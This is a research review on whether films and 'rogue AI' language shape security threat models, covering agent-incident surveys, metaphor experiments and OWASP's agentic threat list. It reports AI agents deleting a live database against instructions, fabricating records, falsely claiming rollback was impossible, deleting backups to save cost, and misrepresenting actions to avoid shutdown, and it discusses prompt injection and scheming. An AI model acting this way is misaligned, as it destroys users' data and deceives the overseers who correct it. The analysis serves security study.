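Lee, He and colleagues (2026), in *The Perils of Agency*, interviewed 35 IBM developers who were building AI agents for users. Nineteen raised concerns about inaccuracy, 16 about actions that nobody could explain or trace, 14 about leaks of private or proprietary information, and 10 about attacks on, or damage to, the systems an agent can reach. Eight worried that an agent would break the rules they had written for it. One complained that "the constraints are not really constraints". Another said the company's security team had caught an agent trying to find and delete a root folder, which can contain everything on a computer.

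The developers attributed agents breaking their operators' rules to weak controls, although such agents fit the broad definition of a rogue AI. Their remedies were ordinary, such as asking the user before deleting anything, limiting the agent's tools and making actions reversible, but these made the agents less useful. Developers prioritized risks to the product's performance, adoption or legal compliance, which suggests that clients and deadlines influence their priorities more than films do.

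The answers of the eight interviewees who mentioned broken rules deserve some weight, because the interviewers' catalogue of risks didn't fully cover that one. But all 35 interviewees worked for IBM and had experience dealing with the risks of agents. The three people who coded the transcripts also worked for IBM, although they settled the themes in discussion with outside colleagues.

Other experts rank the same dangers differently, partly because of how researchers ask. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports the views of 272 AI experts on 24 risks. Over-reliance and unsafe use ranked eighth when the experts picked the three areas that concerned them most for the next five years, but twentieth when they rated severity. The two rankings reflect different groups of people, because experts rated severity only for risks they knew about but could pick any of the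 24 as a top concern. The vividness of some risks may also explain some of the difference.

### Large surveys and their sponsors

Interviews show how people reason, but samples of 25 or 35 are too small to measure how common a fear or an incident is. DSIT and Home Office's *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026), a British government study, uses a representative sample of organisations, which the polling firm Ipsos surveyed between August and December 2025. Phishing, in which a deceptive message tricks someone into giving up a password or money, had affected 38% of businesses in the previous year, and ransomware had affected 1%.

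Some 31% of businesses were using, adopting or considering AI, and 24% of those, or about 7% of all businesses, had security practices for managing AI's risks. The summary gives no separate figure for damage done by a company's own AI agent.

The British interviewers also heard that media coverage of recent large attacks had pushed cyber risk up organisations' agendas. This could reflect the availability heuristic or sensible learning, since the attacks were real. But the share of businesses that trained their staff or raised awareness stayed at 19%. If coverage of real attacks changed so little of what organisations did, fictional attacks would presumably change even less.

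Most of the figures on AI agents come from companies that sell protection. Token Security paid for *Autonomous but Not Controlled* (2026), a survey by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry non-profit. The Paypers describes its sample. IT Brew's *54% of cybersecurity and IT pros faced ‘AI-related security incident’* covers a survey by the security company Check Point. Arkose Labs, which sells protection against fraud and bots, surveyed business leaders, and Black Hat MEA's *AI agent incidents* compares their fears with their budgets. Darktrace's *State of AI Cybersecurity 2026* (2026) draws on another company's annual survey.

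| Survey | Respondents | Company behind it | Headline result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud Security Alliance | 418 IT and security professionals | Token Security | 65% had an incident related to AI agents in the past year |
| Check Point, in IT Brew | 1,042 IT and security professionals | Check Point | 54% had an "AI-related security incident" |
| Arkose Labs | 300 enterprise leaders | Arkose Labs | 97% expect a material incident driven by AI agents within 12 months |
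| Darktrace | More than 1,500 security professionals | Darktrace | 92% are concerned about the impact of AI agents |

These numbers sound alarming partly because the categories are very broad. Check Point's incidents include employees using AI without permission, which 41% reported, and attackers using AI to write phishing messages. Another 24% of its respondents couldn't say whether they had had an incident. Arkose's total combines outside attacks, such as those by fraudsters' bots, with problems caused by a company's own agents, such as an assistant that disobeys instructions.

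The Cloud Security Alliance's survey is more informative. Among organisations that had an incident, 61% suffered data exposure (about 40% of the whole sample) and 43% disruption (about 28%). The published findings don't show how many of these incidents began with a hijacked agent, an excessive permission or an agent that ignored its instructions. Although 68% were highly confident that they could see what was running, 82% had discovered agents they didn't know about. Only 21% had a formal process for retiring agents, and a forgotten agent with working credentials is a mundane risk, much like a former employee's active account.

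Sponsors have an interest in how people interpret such results. Token Security's chief executive, whose company sells newer security controls, told TechIntelPro that agents are "a new type of identity" and that older controls don't work on them. The figures may still be accurate, but a vendor can gain from fear of rogue agents whether or not fiction has influenced its staff.

Many of the questions also concern attackers who use AI. According to the SANS Institute, a security training company, 78% of organisations had seen confirmed or suspected AI-enabled attacks. It also asked leaders whether their priority had moved "toward using AI for defense or toward protecting against AI-enabled threats". Some 63% chose defence and 16% chose protection, so security leaders seem considerably more eager to use AI than to guard against it. The Journal of Accountancy's *As AI use in cybersecurity rises,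 so do the risks* reports from the same research that active use of AI in cybersecurity strategy rose from 50% to 78% in a year.

Practitioners' stated fears are also a poor guide to their organisations' spending. Although 97% of Arkose's respondents expected a material incident, their organisations gave about 6% of their security budgets to the risk from AI agents, and 10% didn't track that risk separately. Black Hat MEA, which runs security conferences, treats this as a gap to close. It may be right, but 6% isn't obviously too little, because a near-certain incident may cost little and organisations also have to spend money on other threats, such as stolen passwords. Anyone who claims that frightening images of AI drive security spending has to explain why the share for AI agents is only about 6%.

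Reconstructing actual incidents tests these fears better than another opinion poll would. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026) describes ROGUE-AI, software that rebuilds a reported agent incident offline, along with a matched version that lacks only the suspected cause. The software reproduced the harm in 89% of 108 replications. Agents built on five current models still made the original mistake in 18% to 33% of runs, and they rarely caused harm when the suspected cause was missing. Most of the incidents with real-world harm involved no attacker, and the agent missed an ordinary hazard while doing its job.

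Defences against prompt injection wouldn't have helped in those cases, because there were no injected instructions to find. A warning that named the hazard and its consequence reduced harm with all five models. Reported incidents are not a random sample. People are probably more inclined to report dramatic failures than dull ones, so dull failures may be even more common than the reports suggest. The IBM developers' worries about inaccuracy and weak controls fit this record better than a general dread of agents does.

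### The study that is missing

None of these surveys asked practitioners both what they read or watch and what they put in a threat model. *How Well Can LLM Agents Simulate End-User Security and Privacy Attitudes* (2026) notes that threat modelling and similar methods depend heavily on the assessor's knowledge, assumptions and experience, which often leads to blind spots. Films could plausibly supply some of those assumptions, which is a good reason to ask about both.

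A suitable study would recruit people who write or approve threat models at work. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) recommends involving both machine-learning and security specialists, because a threat model that lacks either perspective may be too abstract to use or too narrow to anticipate new threats. The sample should therefore include both. The invitation shouldn't mention fiction, because that will attract enthusiasts and reveal what the researchers hope to find.

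Each participant would get the same description of a system, such as the email agent described earlier, and list what could go wrong before seeing anyone else's list. They would then rank the threats, divide a fixed budget among defences, and draw the causes and consequences of one threat with controls on each side, as the developers in Lee and colleagues' study did. Coders who knew nothing about the participants would sort the answers, with separate categories for agents with their own goals, hijacked agents and simple mistakes.

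Questions about fiction would come last. Participants would mark the films, novels and games they knew on a list with a few invented titles, included to catch people who exaggerate. They would also say whether they found each story realistic, since Dillon's interviews suggest that some experts know *The Terminator* mainly from arguing against it. The researchers would also need to record age, job, technical experience and exposure to news about real incidents.

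Even a strong correlation would leave the cause uncertain, because people who already worry about AI may choose films about it. The study would therefore need an experiment too. Before the exercise, one randomly chosen group could watch a clip about a rogue AI, while another watched an equally gripping clip about something else. If 30% of the first group and 20% of the second would list a rogue agent, the researchers would need about 290 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. That is more than twice as many practitioners as Grosse and colleagues recruited. If the clip raised the share from 20% to 40%, about 80 people in each group would be enough.

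The most interesting result would be how the film group treated the other threats on its list. If the group added a rogue agent and kept everything else, the clip would have broadened its thinking. If it dropped stolen passwords or cut funding for defenses against them, Schneier's complaint about movie plots would have some direct support. The effect of a clip shown just before a test may also wear off within days, so the researchers should compare participants' real threat models and permissions before the study and six months later, if employers allow it.

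The researchers could test whether any change was an improvement by applying each participant's chosen defences to replays of past incidents and measuring how much harm the defences prevented. This would be much better than asking experts whether a threat model looks sensible. It would still favour people who prepare for familiar accidents, because replays don't test how well someone anticipates failures that haven't happened yet.

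## Experiments on fiction, metaphor and the judgement of risk

In most experiments on fiction, metaphor and risk, the participants were members of the public who answered questions about weapons, crime or AI in general. The experiments are therefore better evidence about how images affect judgement than about how security teams work.

### Killer robots

Governments have argued for years about whether to ban autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human decision. Supporters of a ban call the weapons "killer robots", and opponents accuse the supporters of using films to frighten the public. The political scientists Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter tested that accusation in a survey experiment published in 2018 and summarised it for the website Good Authority.

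Young and Carpenter asked a representative sample of 1,000 Americans which popular films and series they had seen, including several about killer robots. Half answered these questions before giving their views on autonomous weapons, so that the films would be fresh in their minds, and the other half answered them afterwards. Young and Carpenter also tested whether the phrase "killer robots" changed people's views.

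Neither the phrase nor the order of the questions had a significant effect on the sample as a whole. People who had seen a lot of science fiction were more opposed to autonomous weapons, and the keenest fans, but no other group, were even more opposed if they had answered the film questions first. Young and Carpenter call the effect among fans strong but give no figure for it in their summary.

The link between watching films and opposing the weapons is only a correlation. The effect of question order is better evidence of influence because the order varied independently of people's tastes. But that effect appeared in only a small part of the sample. If one person in ten were a keen fan, Young and Carpenter would have been comparing two groups of about 50.

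The result for fans matters most for computer security, which probably attracts more than its share of them. Some of the AI researchers in Dillon's interviews had chosen their work partly because of science fiction. So the lack of an effect on the public is only weak evidence that security teams are unaffected. But fans who work in security know much more about computers than other fans do, and a survey of the public can't show how much that knowledge protects them.

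Carpenter had found no effect from the label in an earlier survey either. Support for a ban campaign stayed the same whether she called it the "Campaign to Stop Killer Robots" or a campaign to ban fully autonomous weapons. She concluded that people fear the weapons themselves, although she thought the label did affect media coverage. *Building Social Science Knowledge on Public Attitudes and Autonomous Weapons* (Duck of Minerva, 2016), another researcher's reply to Carpenter, reports that support for the weapons rises when a survey presents them as more necessary. A reason to want the weapons seems to influence people more than a frightening name does.

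Specialists have sometimes seen a stronger influence from films. ICDS (2018), an Estonian defence think tank, quotes Paul Scharre, who worked on the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, as being "continually struck by how much the Terminator films influence debate". Scharre could be right about the debate among specialists even if films have little effect on public opinion. For *Rethinking the Political Science Fiction Nexus*, Carpenter interviewed leading campaigners and observed them at their events. These methods suit a small group of insiders better than a poll does, but they can't show what the insiders would have thought without *The Terminator*.

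### A beast or a virus

Most security terms don't refer to films. If a single word such as "escape" influences a threat model, it probably does so as a metaphor. Psychologists have tested the effects of single-word metaphors, but for crime rather than security.

In *Metaphors We Think With*, Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2011) gave 485 students a short report on rising crime in an invented city called Addison. Half read that crime was a wild beast preying on the city and lurking in every neighbourhood, and half that it was a virus infecting the city and plaguing every neighbourhood. Both groups saw the same crime figures. The students were then asked what Addison should do. Enforcement, such as more police or harsher penalties, made up 74% of the beast group's suggestions and 56% of the virus group's. The rest favoured reforms, such as better schools and less poverty.

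In their second experiment, the two reports differed by only one word, and the gap was nearly as large, at 71% to 54%. In the third, people thought of a synonym for "beast" or "virus" and then read a report without the metaphor. The gap disappeared, which suggests the word matters only when it describes the problem.

In the fourth experiment, which resembles threat modelling more closely, 178 people chose one of four subjects to investigate before they advised the city. In the beast group, 40% chose the police or the prisons, compared with 22% in the virus group. Influence at this stage could be worse than a shift in one opinion, because what a team investigates first affects what it learns and therefore what it investigates next. The metaphor had no such effect in a fifth experiment, where it came at the end of the report instead of the beginning.

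People rarely noticed the metaphor's influence. Only 3% of participants in the first experiment and 7% in the second named it as the most influential part of the report, while most pointed to the crime figures. If security staff are similar, asking them whether the word "rogue" affected their judgement won't reveal much.

Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2013), in *Natural Language Metaphors Covertly Influence Reasoning*, found that the metaphor for crime still had an effect when people chose from a list of measures. Steen, Reijnierse and Burgers (2014), in *When Do Natural Language Metaphors Influence Reasoning?*, repeated this version of the experiment four times, once in Dutch and three times in English. They added a neutral report that called crime a "problem", and versions of the report without the original's other metaphors, such as the city's weakened "defense systems".

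The metaphor had no effect in any of the four experiments. The last one, with 1,026 people in the analysis, had a good chance of detecting even a small effect. But reading about rising crime made people favour enforcement more, whichever word the report used. On a scale from 0 to 2, average support for enforcement rose from 1.16 to 1.44 in the Dutch experiment and from 0.75 to 1.15 in the first American one. A detailed account of an AI agent deleting a database might likewise affect a security team more than what the report calls the agent.

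Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2015), in *Measuring Effects of Metaphor in a Dynamic Opinion Landscape*, replied that the problem was one item on the list, neighbourhood watch programmes. People had rated these as closer to enforcement in 2011, but by 2014 they rated them as closer to reform. The researchers reclassified the item and combined Steen and colleagues' largest experiment with a new one of their own. With the new classification, 34.0% of people who read "beast" chose enforcement, against 29.6% of those who read "virus". With the old classification, the same data pointed in the opposite direction. The researchers had a good reason for the change, but the effect is not very robust, because its direction depends on how one item is classified.

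Thibodeau and Boroditsky also ran an experiment without the disputed item, in which 521 people chose between more street patrols and school reform. In the beast group, 61.0% chose patrols, compared with 53.4% in the virus group. They report this as statistically significant, but they tested whether more than half of all answers matched the metaphor. A direct comparison of the two groups gives a gap of 7.6 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from about −1 to 16. That range includes both no effect and an effect almost as large as the original.

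| Experiment | People who saw either word | Chose enforcement after "beast" | Chose enforcement after "virus" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2011, several metaphorical words | 485 | 74% | 56% |
| 2011, one word | 253 | 71% | 54% |
| 2011, word shown before the report | 236 | 64% | 65% |
| 2014, largest follow-up, old classification | 697 | 53% | 55% |
| 2015, patrols or school reform only | 521 | 61% | 53% |

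Another 329 people in the 2014 follow-up read the neutral version, and 56% of them chose enforcement.

Christmann and Göhring (2016), in *A German-language replication study analysing the role of figurative speech in reasoning*, asked 115 German students and graduates the original open question. They report a successful replication, but they used a one-tailed test, which detects only a difference in the expected direction, and left out the quarter of answers that mixed enforcement and reform equally. When they included the mixed answers, the difference was no longer significant.

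A single metaphor probably has a small effect at most, and the effect may depend on the topic and on how researchers ask the question. People's existing beliefs about a problem seem to matter more. In 2011 Thibodeau and Boroditsky thought the metaphor could matter more than the difference between Democrats and Republicans. But in their 2015 experiment with two options, 70.7% of Republicans and 48.8% of Democrats chose patrols, a gap nearly three times as large as the metaphor's effect.

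### Does talk of catastrophe distract people?

Critics of rogue-AI stories often say the stories distract people from harms AI is already causing. *Big bang, low bar*, a paper on how people discuss risk in public, quotes a *Nature* editorial that complained about talk of "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". This argument requires four premises.

1. Stories about an AI catastrophe make people more worried about catastrophe.
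2. Worry is limited, so these people become less worried about present harms, such as bias, misinformation and lost jobs.
3. Governments, companies and funders respond by putting less effort into the present harms.
4. That effort would have done more good than whatever replaced it.

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether worry about catastrophe reduces worry about present harms. They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024. The first had 3,000 American participants, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans. One group read five headlines and opening paragraphs about AI threatening humanity's existence, a second read about immediate harms, and a third read about benefits. A control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines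 in the style of the *New York Times*, so that differences in style wouldn't affect the results.

The catastrophe headlines made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe. On a five-point scale, their ratings were 0.28 points higher than the control group's in the first experiment and 0.25 points higher in the third. Reading the headlines didn't consistently lower ratings of immediate harms, as distraction would have. In the first experiment, it raised ratings of AI's capability to cause those harms by 0.18 points.

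One result did suggest distraction. In the second experiment, people who had read about catastrophe rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. The difference narrowly missed significance after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for testing multiple hypotheses. In the larger third experiment, people who had read about catastrophe rated the impact 0.11 points higher (95% interval roughly −0.2 to 0.4, calculated from the published figures). A simple average of the two estimates is a drop of about 0.15 points, which would be small even if real.

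The paper's title is thus a little firmer than its results. In the University of Zurich's announcement, Hoes makes a more careful claim that seems right: talking about distant dangers doesn't automatically make people less alert to present ones. *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes*, an essay about the study, goes further, arguing that one worry about AI usually adds to another. The increase in the first experiment supports this, but the weaker results in the later experiments leave it uncertain.

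People who work on AI may find the distraction argument more convincing than the experiments justify. *Expert views about missing AI narratives* reports interviews in which some experts feared that stories about superintelligence distract from more pressing issues. One interviewee said that vivid thought experiments make the subject "a very easy thing to talk about", but that the greatest risk may lie elsewhere. This resembles the availability heuristic, and it may well be true of conversations at conferences. But the experts were describing what they thought happened to other people, and none had measured it.

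A higher rating on a questionnaire also doesn't mean that anyone will act. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), who work for campaigning and policy groups, argue that messages about extinction haven't produced sustained mobilisation. They think concern rises more when people hear about closer harms, such as damage to jobs, relationships and mental health. If they are right, the critics may be overestimating the effect of catastrophe stories.

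Hoes and Gilardi didn't test how institutions spend their money, which is where the distraction argument is most plausible in computer security. An engineer building a detector for rogue agents can't use the same hours to remove old accounts. Similarly, if the budget is fixed, spending more on one defence leaves less for others, even if nobody has become less concerned about the other threats. A frightened director might instead increase the whole budget, or pay for narrow permissions, which help with several threats. Testing this would require comparing budgets before and after people become more worried about rogue AI.

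The headlines weren't fiction either, although Hoes called the existential threats "sci-fi doom" when she announced the study online. A two-hour film might have a stronger effect than five news items, or a weaker one because viewers know it is fiction.

### The lawyers' complaint

Some legal scholars worry that fiction has too much influence on AI law. De Cooman and Petit (2023) point out in *Asimov for Lawmakers* that many emerging AI laws mention Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics, which tell a robot not to harm people, to obey them, and to protect itself, in that order of priority. A 2017 European Parliament resolution on robotics mentioned both the Three Laws and *Frankenstein*. But in Asimov's stories the Three Laws usually go wrong. The stories are most useful for showing how a sensible-sounding rule can fail, and a lawmaker who copies only the rules misses this.

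This is good evidence that lawmakers took up an image from fiction, because the documents cite it, but it doesn't show that any duty or penalty would have been different without Asimov. A parliament may add a famous name to the preamble of a text it had already decided to write. Rosborough (2021), in *Science Fiction and AI*, considers fiction a powerful influence on legal thinking and compares this influence with the mythical origins of copyright law. The comparison suggests that lawyers relied on stories long before they had to think about AI.

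A stronger complaint is that decades of films about murderous machines have prejudiced the public against AI, and that lawmakers should allow for this prejudice before they pause AI development or require companies to get a licence. Young and Carpenter's experiment doesn't fit this argument well, because neither the killer-robot label nor a reminder of the films changed opinion in the sample as a whole. When asked for their reasons, most people gave moral or practical objections, and few mentioned science fiction. The crime experiments suggest that people may not know what has influenced them, so the films could still have had an effect, but the lawyers' argument needs evidence that they did.

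The experiments can't rule out a slow effect either. Almost every American adult has grown up with these films, so a reminder in a survey may add little to an attitude formed in childhood. Researchers can't easily find a comparable group who have never heard of *The Terminator*. If the effect is this hard to measure, lawmakers can't know how much to allow for it, and they might correct in the wrong direction, because films can make a danger seem silly as well as frightening.

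Even a proven bias wouldn't settle whether a law is a good idea. Opponents of a moratorium also argue that it would be difficult to lift, and opponents of licensing argue that it would hold back new competitors. These objections depend on how markets and governments behave. Films about robots don't make them stronger or weaker, and don't change the dangers that a law is supposed to prevent.

David Benson, who teaches strategy at an American air force school, makes a similar complaint about military planning in The Strategy Bridge's *AI in Fiction and the Future of War*. He thinks fiction leads officers to discuss automated weapons and AI strategists while ignoring office software that could already automate daily tasks. He also thinks a focus on extreme outcomes draws effort away from likely problems, such as simple malfunctions. He gives no figures, and officers have obvious professional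 reasons to be interested in weapons. But he also says that, while collaborating on real AI coaching tools, he only really grasped the idea when he read *Seed*, a web comic in which a woman with social anxiety gets advice from an AI.

### Giving developers stories on purpose

Loureiro-Koechlin, Córdoba-Pachón and colleagues (2022), in *Vision*, describe FiVu, a pilot study led from Lancaster University that tried to use that kind of insight to find threats. The researchers wanted to help software developers who have no security expert to consult. They used design fiction, which places an imaginary product in a story so that people can discuss how it would affect the world around it.

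The team invented GeneVault, a health app "from hell" that analyses a person's genome, stores the results in the cloud and might control medical devices. Four security experts listed threats to it. Three science-fiction enthusiasts then read the description and the experts' list, and suggested about 20 stories, films and episodes that these brought to mind. One of the researchers spent several days reviewing the suggestions and used three of them to write one-page stories about GeneVault. The sources were a short story by Dian Girard, the *Black Mirror* episode "Nosedive", in which people constantly rate one another, and N. K. Jemisin's *Emergency Skin*. An artist drew a cartoon for each story. In one, GeneVault stops a user with a health condition from buying alcohol.

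The workshop participants were master's and doctoral students with software development experience, rather than members of working development teams. They spent 20 minutes listing threats to GeneVault before reading any stories. In each of three more 20-minute sessions, they read one of the stories and listed more threats.

All four lists were different. The students came up with problems the experts had missed, including possible age discrimination, but they didn't mention code flaws or insider threats, which the experts had listed. Many of the ideas inspired by the stories concerned society and the protection of vulnerable people. The researchers admit that turning these into problems a developer could fix would take more work. In a questionnaire, the students agreed that the stories had given them new ideas, but were slightly less sure that the workshop would suit a real project.

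FiVu is encouraging but can't show that the stories helped. The paper doesn't report how many students took part or how many threats they found, and no comparison group did the exercise without stories. The students also had three times as long with the stories as without them, and were told to look for further threats each time. They might have found just as many new threats after a break, or with a plain list of people the app could harm. A fairer test would give another group the same four sessions with ordinary prompts, and ask experts to judge both sets of threats without knowing which group produced them.

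The threats that the students missed are at least as interesting as the ones they found. A developer who thought of age discrimination but not of an employee misusing patients' genetic data would have a broader threat model than most, but it would still have a serious gap. The researchers suggest leaving out the security experts in future because they contributed least to the stories. That would save time, but a team would lose the experts' list, which revealed this gap. Stories seem more useful alongside a routine check for mundane risks than in place of one.

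The method was also too laborious for most companies, as the researchers acknowledge. Nick Merrill's "Security Fictions" (2020) avoids some of this work by having software developers make up the scenarios in a workshop run as a game. Developers know their product, so their scenarios may be easier to turn into fixes. But they may invent only the kinds of attack they already have in mind, whereas someone else's story can introduce a concern they don't share.

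Adam Shostack uses fiction mainly to teach. His book *Threats: What Every Engineer Should Learn from Star Wars* (2023) uses the films to explain attacks that security engineers already recognise. Much of it follows STRIDE, a list of six kinds of threat that begins with spoofing, which means pretending to be someone or something else. Luke Skywalker and Han Solo do this when they put on stolen stormtrooper armour. The list comes from security practice and the film only makes it easier to remember, so the film doesn't determine which threats engineers consider. This avoids much of the danger of a movie-plot threat. But a memorable example isn't necessarily easy to apply, and a student who remembers the stolen armour might still overlook a forged email.

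Armed forces have used fiction for longer-range planning. One method is threatcasting, which the futurist Brian David Johnson developed and later took to the Army Cyber Institute at West Point, the US Army's academy. Participants hear from experts, then in small groups imagine a particular person facing a particular threat about ten years ahead. They work backwards, asking which events would lead to it, what warning signs would appear and what organisations could do in the meantime. The institute has turned some of the results into comics for soldiers.

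These scenarios are vivid and specific, the qualities Schneier distrusts in movie plots. Working backwards should reduce the problem, because an early step such as securing a supplier's software may help against many attacks. But working backwards could also lead a group to spend years watching for the warning signs of one invented event. The method is hard to evaluate because the scenarios are set about a decade ahead. Even then, a few that came true would prove little without a count of those that didn't and, for comparison, forecasts from similar people who wrote no stories.

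No known trial compares Merrill's game, Shostack's teaching or threatcasting with an equally long exercise that uses no fiction. Broader research on creativity doesn't settle whether fiction helps. *Effects of Science Fiction on Creativity*, a meta-analysis, found only five suitable studies. Their combined estimate was a medium-sized benefit, but it wasn't statistically significant, and the results varied a lot between studies.

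Scenarios have become much more common in computing research. *Scenarios in Computing Research* (Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues, 2025) found 59 papers from the previous decade that used them to explore future technology, rising from about two a year between 2015 and 2020 to 15 in 2024. Anticipating threats was one of the five main purposes. Barnett and colleagues also repeat an older warning that scenarios are "always selective", since somebody has to decide which futures to describe.

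One way to limit this problem is to read more widely. Hudson, Finn and Wylie (2023), in *What can science fiction tell us about the future of artificial intelligence*, analysed almost 100 recent works of science fiction, interviewed technologists and writers, and held a workshop to identify themes for AI policy. They wanted to look beyond stories about killer robots. Finn had complained about the influence of such stories in the *New York Times*, and Young and Carpenter presented their experiment partly as a reply to him. A hundred stories will suggest more kinds of failure than *The Terminator* does, but they still over-represent failures that make good stories.

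### From volunteers to security teams

Most of the people in these experiments had little reason to get the answer right. A participant paid a dollar to advise an imaginary city on crime loses nothing if the advice is bad. A security manager can consult records, has colleagues who will object to a bad plan, and could be fired for one. These differences should weaken the effect of a single word on the manager's judgement.

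Experience may also make people less susceptible to frightening metaphors. *Communicating telecom fraud risk in anti-telefraud messages* reports two experiments that described loan fraud as an enemy, a virus or an issue. The first found no overall effect on attitudes. In the second, people who read about fraud as an enemy considered it more severe than people who read about it as an issue, but only if they had no previous experience of telecom fraud. The wording had no effect on support for action against the fraud, whereas people with experience gave it higher priority. The difference in perceived severity appeared in only one subgroup of one experiment, and having encountered fraud isn't the same as being trained to prevent it.

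People learn to judge well when they make similar decisions often and soon find out whether they were right. A security team that blocks phishing messages gets this feedback every day. The same team may go years without seeing an AI agent pursue a goal of its own, and if nothing happens, it can't tell whether its defences worked or the threat was never there. Practice should therefore correct fiction's influence on estimates of phishing risk much faster than its influence on estimates of rogue AI risk. Experienced staff could be excellent at judging the risk of stolen passwords but no better than anyone else at judging the risk of rogue AI.

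Safety specialists also use images to explain accidents, such as a row of falling dominoes or slices of Swiss cheese whose holes line up. *How Metaphors of Organizational Accidents and Their Graphical Representations Can Guide* argues that these images can bias risk analysis as well as help it. An analyst looking for the first domino may miss that several ordinary conditions combined to cause an accident. This is an argument, not an experimental finding, but it is a good reason not to assume that expertise makes people immune to metaphors.

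The experiments also exposed people only briefly, to one report, five headlines or a few questions about films, and measured the effect within minutes. Practitioners may hear the phrase "rogue agent" every week in sales pitches, at conferences and from colleagues. Repetition could produce a larger effect than any of these experiments found, or people could stop noticing the phrase. Similarly, a team will probably enjoy the novelty of its first fiction workshop, as the FiVu students seem to have done, but may be less inventive by the tenth.

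Finally, the experiments measured opinions and the workshops produced lists of threats, but a company still has to decide which threats to act on, find the money, and persuade its engineers to change the system. Enthusiasm and exaggerated fear can both disappear at any of these stages.

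## How published threat lists describe rogue AI

Many security teams start a threat model from a published list of threats, so the wording of a popular list can influence people who have never thought about where its images came from. OWASP (2025) released its Top 10 for Agentic Applications on 9 December, after working with more than 100 specialists. The tenth entry is "Rogue Agents".

### What counts as rogue

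A member of the list's review board quotes OWASP's definition in a newsletter post, Resilient Cyber's *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*. The definition covers "malicious or compromised AI agents" that stray from their purpose or exceed what they are allowed to do, and that act "harmfully, deceptively, or parasitically" among people or other agents. Palo Alto Networks' phrase "compromised or malicious agents" is therefore close to the official wording. The language about misalignment and self-directed action comes from OWASP's launch announcement.

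The definition doesn't fit the announcement's own example very well. Sotiropoulos and colleagues, who led the list and wrote the announcement, illustrate the entry with a coding agent from Replit that deleted a live database in July 2025 despite instructions to change nothing. Help Net Security's *Prompt injection still drives most agentic AI security failures in production* reports that the agent also made up thousands of records and wrongly said a rollback was impossible. No attacker had compromised the agent, and calling it malicious would require evidence of a motive.

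The entry covers what an agent does after it starts to go wrong, whatever the cause. PointGuard AI's *OWASP ASI10*, a vendor's summary, lists prompt injection and tampered components among the possible triggers. It also lists "goal drift and scheming", in which an agent appears obedient while pursuing a hidden objective. Other patterns include agents that take over trusted workflows, work together against their operators, or copy themselves. In one of OWASP's scenarios, an agent told to reduce cloud costs deletes the backups because storing them is expensive. A badly chosen goal and permission to delete are enough to cause this, even if the agent has no resentment or wish for freedom.

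Readers of the list have interpreted "rogue" in several ways. Microsoft describes rogue agents as "drifting or being compromised", while *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (2026) shortens the entry to "rogue agent misalignment". *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026), a catalogue of 487 publicly reported events, also counts agents that attackers operate as rogue. The security firm Zealynx warns that the word is "easy to overread" and doesn't imply malice in any human sense.

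In 2024 the security company Trend Micro used the word "rogue" even more loosely. It said that a help chatbot "has gone rogue" when it answers questions about career development with other people's salaries. One red-teamer whom Thurner and colleagues interviewed had found almost the same fault in Copilot and called it a misconfiguration. An administrator would fix either system by removing its access to the salary data.

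### What each entry requires

The table below lists the minimum conditions that would produce each problem, inferred from OWASP's definitions. "Own aims" means the AI pursues a goal that neither its operator nor an attacker gave it.

| Entry | What would be enough to cause it | Does it require own aims? |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Agent Goal Hijack | An attacker who plants instructions | No |
| 2. Tool Misuse and Exploitation | A mistake with a powerful tool, or an attacker | No |
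| 3. Identity and Privilege Abuse | An attacker who exploits excess access | No |
| 4. Agentic Supply Chain Vulnerabilities | An attacker who tampers with a component | No |
| 5. Unexpected Code Execution | An attacker, or faulty code that the agent writes and runs | No |
| 6. Memory and Context Poisoning | An attacker who plants false information | No |
| 7. Insecure Inter-Agent Communication | An attacker and unprotected messages | No |
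| 8. Cascading Failures | One fault that spreads between agents | No |
| 9. Human-Agent Trust Exploitation | An attacker or bad design, and a trusting user | No, though an AI with own aims could do it |
| 10. Rogue Agents | An attacker, or a badly specified goal | No, though the entry explicitly includes it |

None of the ten entries requires an AI like those in films, and only the last clearly allows for one. The risks in *Backtracking Agent Applications Security Incidents* (2026) don't require such an AI either. The paper attributes all the risks that target an agent's own functions to two kinds of attack, both of which feed the agent malicious data. It treats the rest as ordinary software risks, such as privilege escalation, or as problems outside the application, such as social engineering and insider threats. Every category assumes an attacker, so Replit's agent doesn't clearly fit any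 of them.

A threat model that left out failures without an attacker would have a serious gap. Of the 184 records in which Kumar and colleagues found real harm, 87 had no attacker. Some of those 87 concern physical machines that don't use generative AI. Among generative systems where the agent itself acted, 34 of the 81 harmful events (about 42%) had no attacker. These figures can't establish how often agents fail, because the registry depends on what people choose to publish, and the researchers' employer sells security products for agents. They are still enough to justify including such failures in a threat model.

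Security tests often leave out harm that an agent causes by mistake. Kumar and colleagues found that all 1,054 test cases in InjecAgent, a test set for agents, involved an attacker's hidden instruction. An agent could pass them all and still accidentally delete a database. The *Threat Modeling Manifesto* warned about this excessive attention to adversaries, who here are human hackers.

### The same risks without the word "rogue"

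*Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) is joint guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate, the NSA and other intelligence and cybersecurity agencies across five countries. It sorts risks into five types: privilege, design and configuration, behaviour, structure, and accountability. The agencies tell organisations never to give agents broad or unrestricted access, and to use them only for low-risk tasks. They also suggest considering whether a repetitive process could be eliminated altogether.

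The section on behaviour describes conduct that would suit a film. Agents may misrepresent their actions to avoid being shut down, or hide weaknesses they have discovered. But the headings, "Goal misalignment and unintended behaviour" and "Deceptive behaviour", are plain. In one example, an agent told to maximise a system's uptime disables security updates to avoid restarts. In the longer scenario that opens the section, the malicious party is a human employee, who asks an agent to install a security patch and also clean up the firewall logs. The agent obeys because its permissions allow it.

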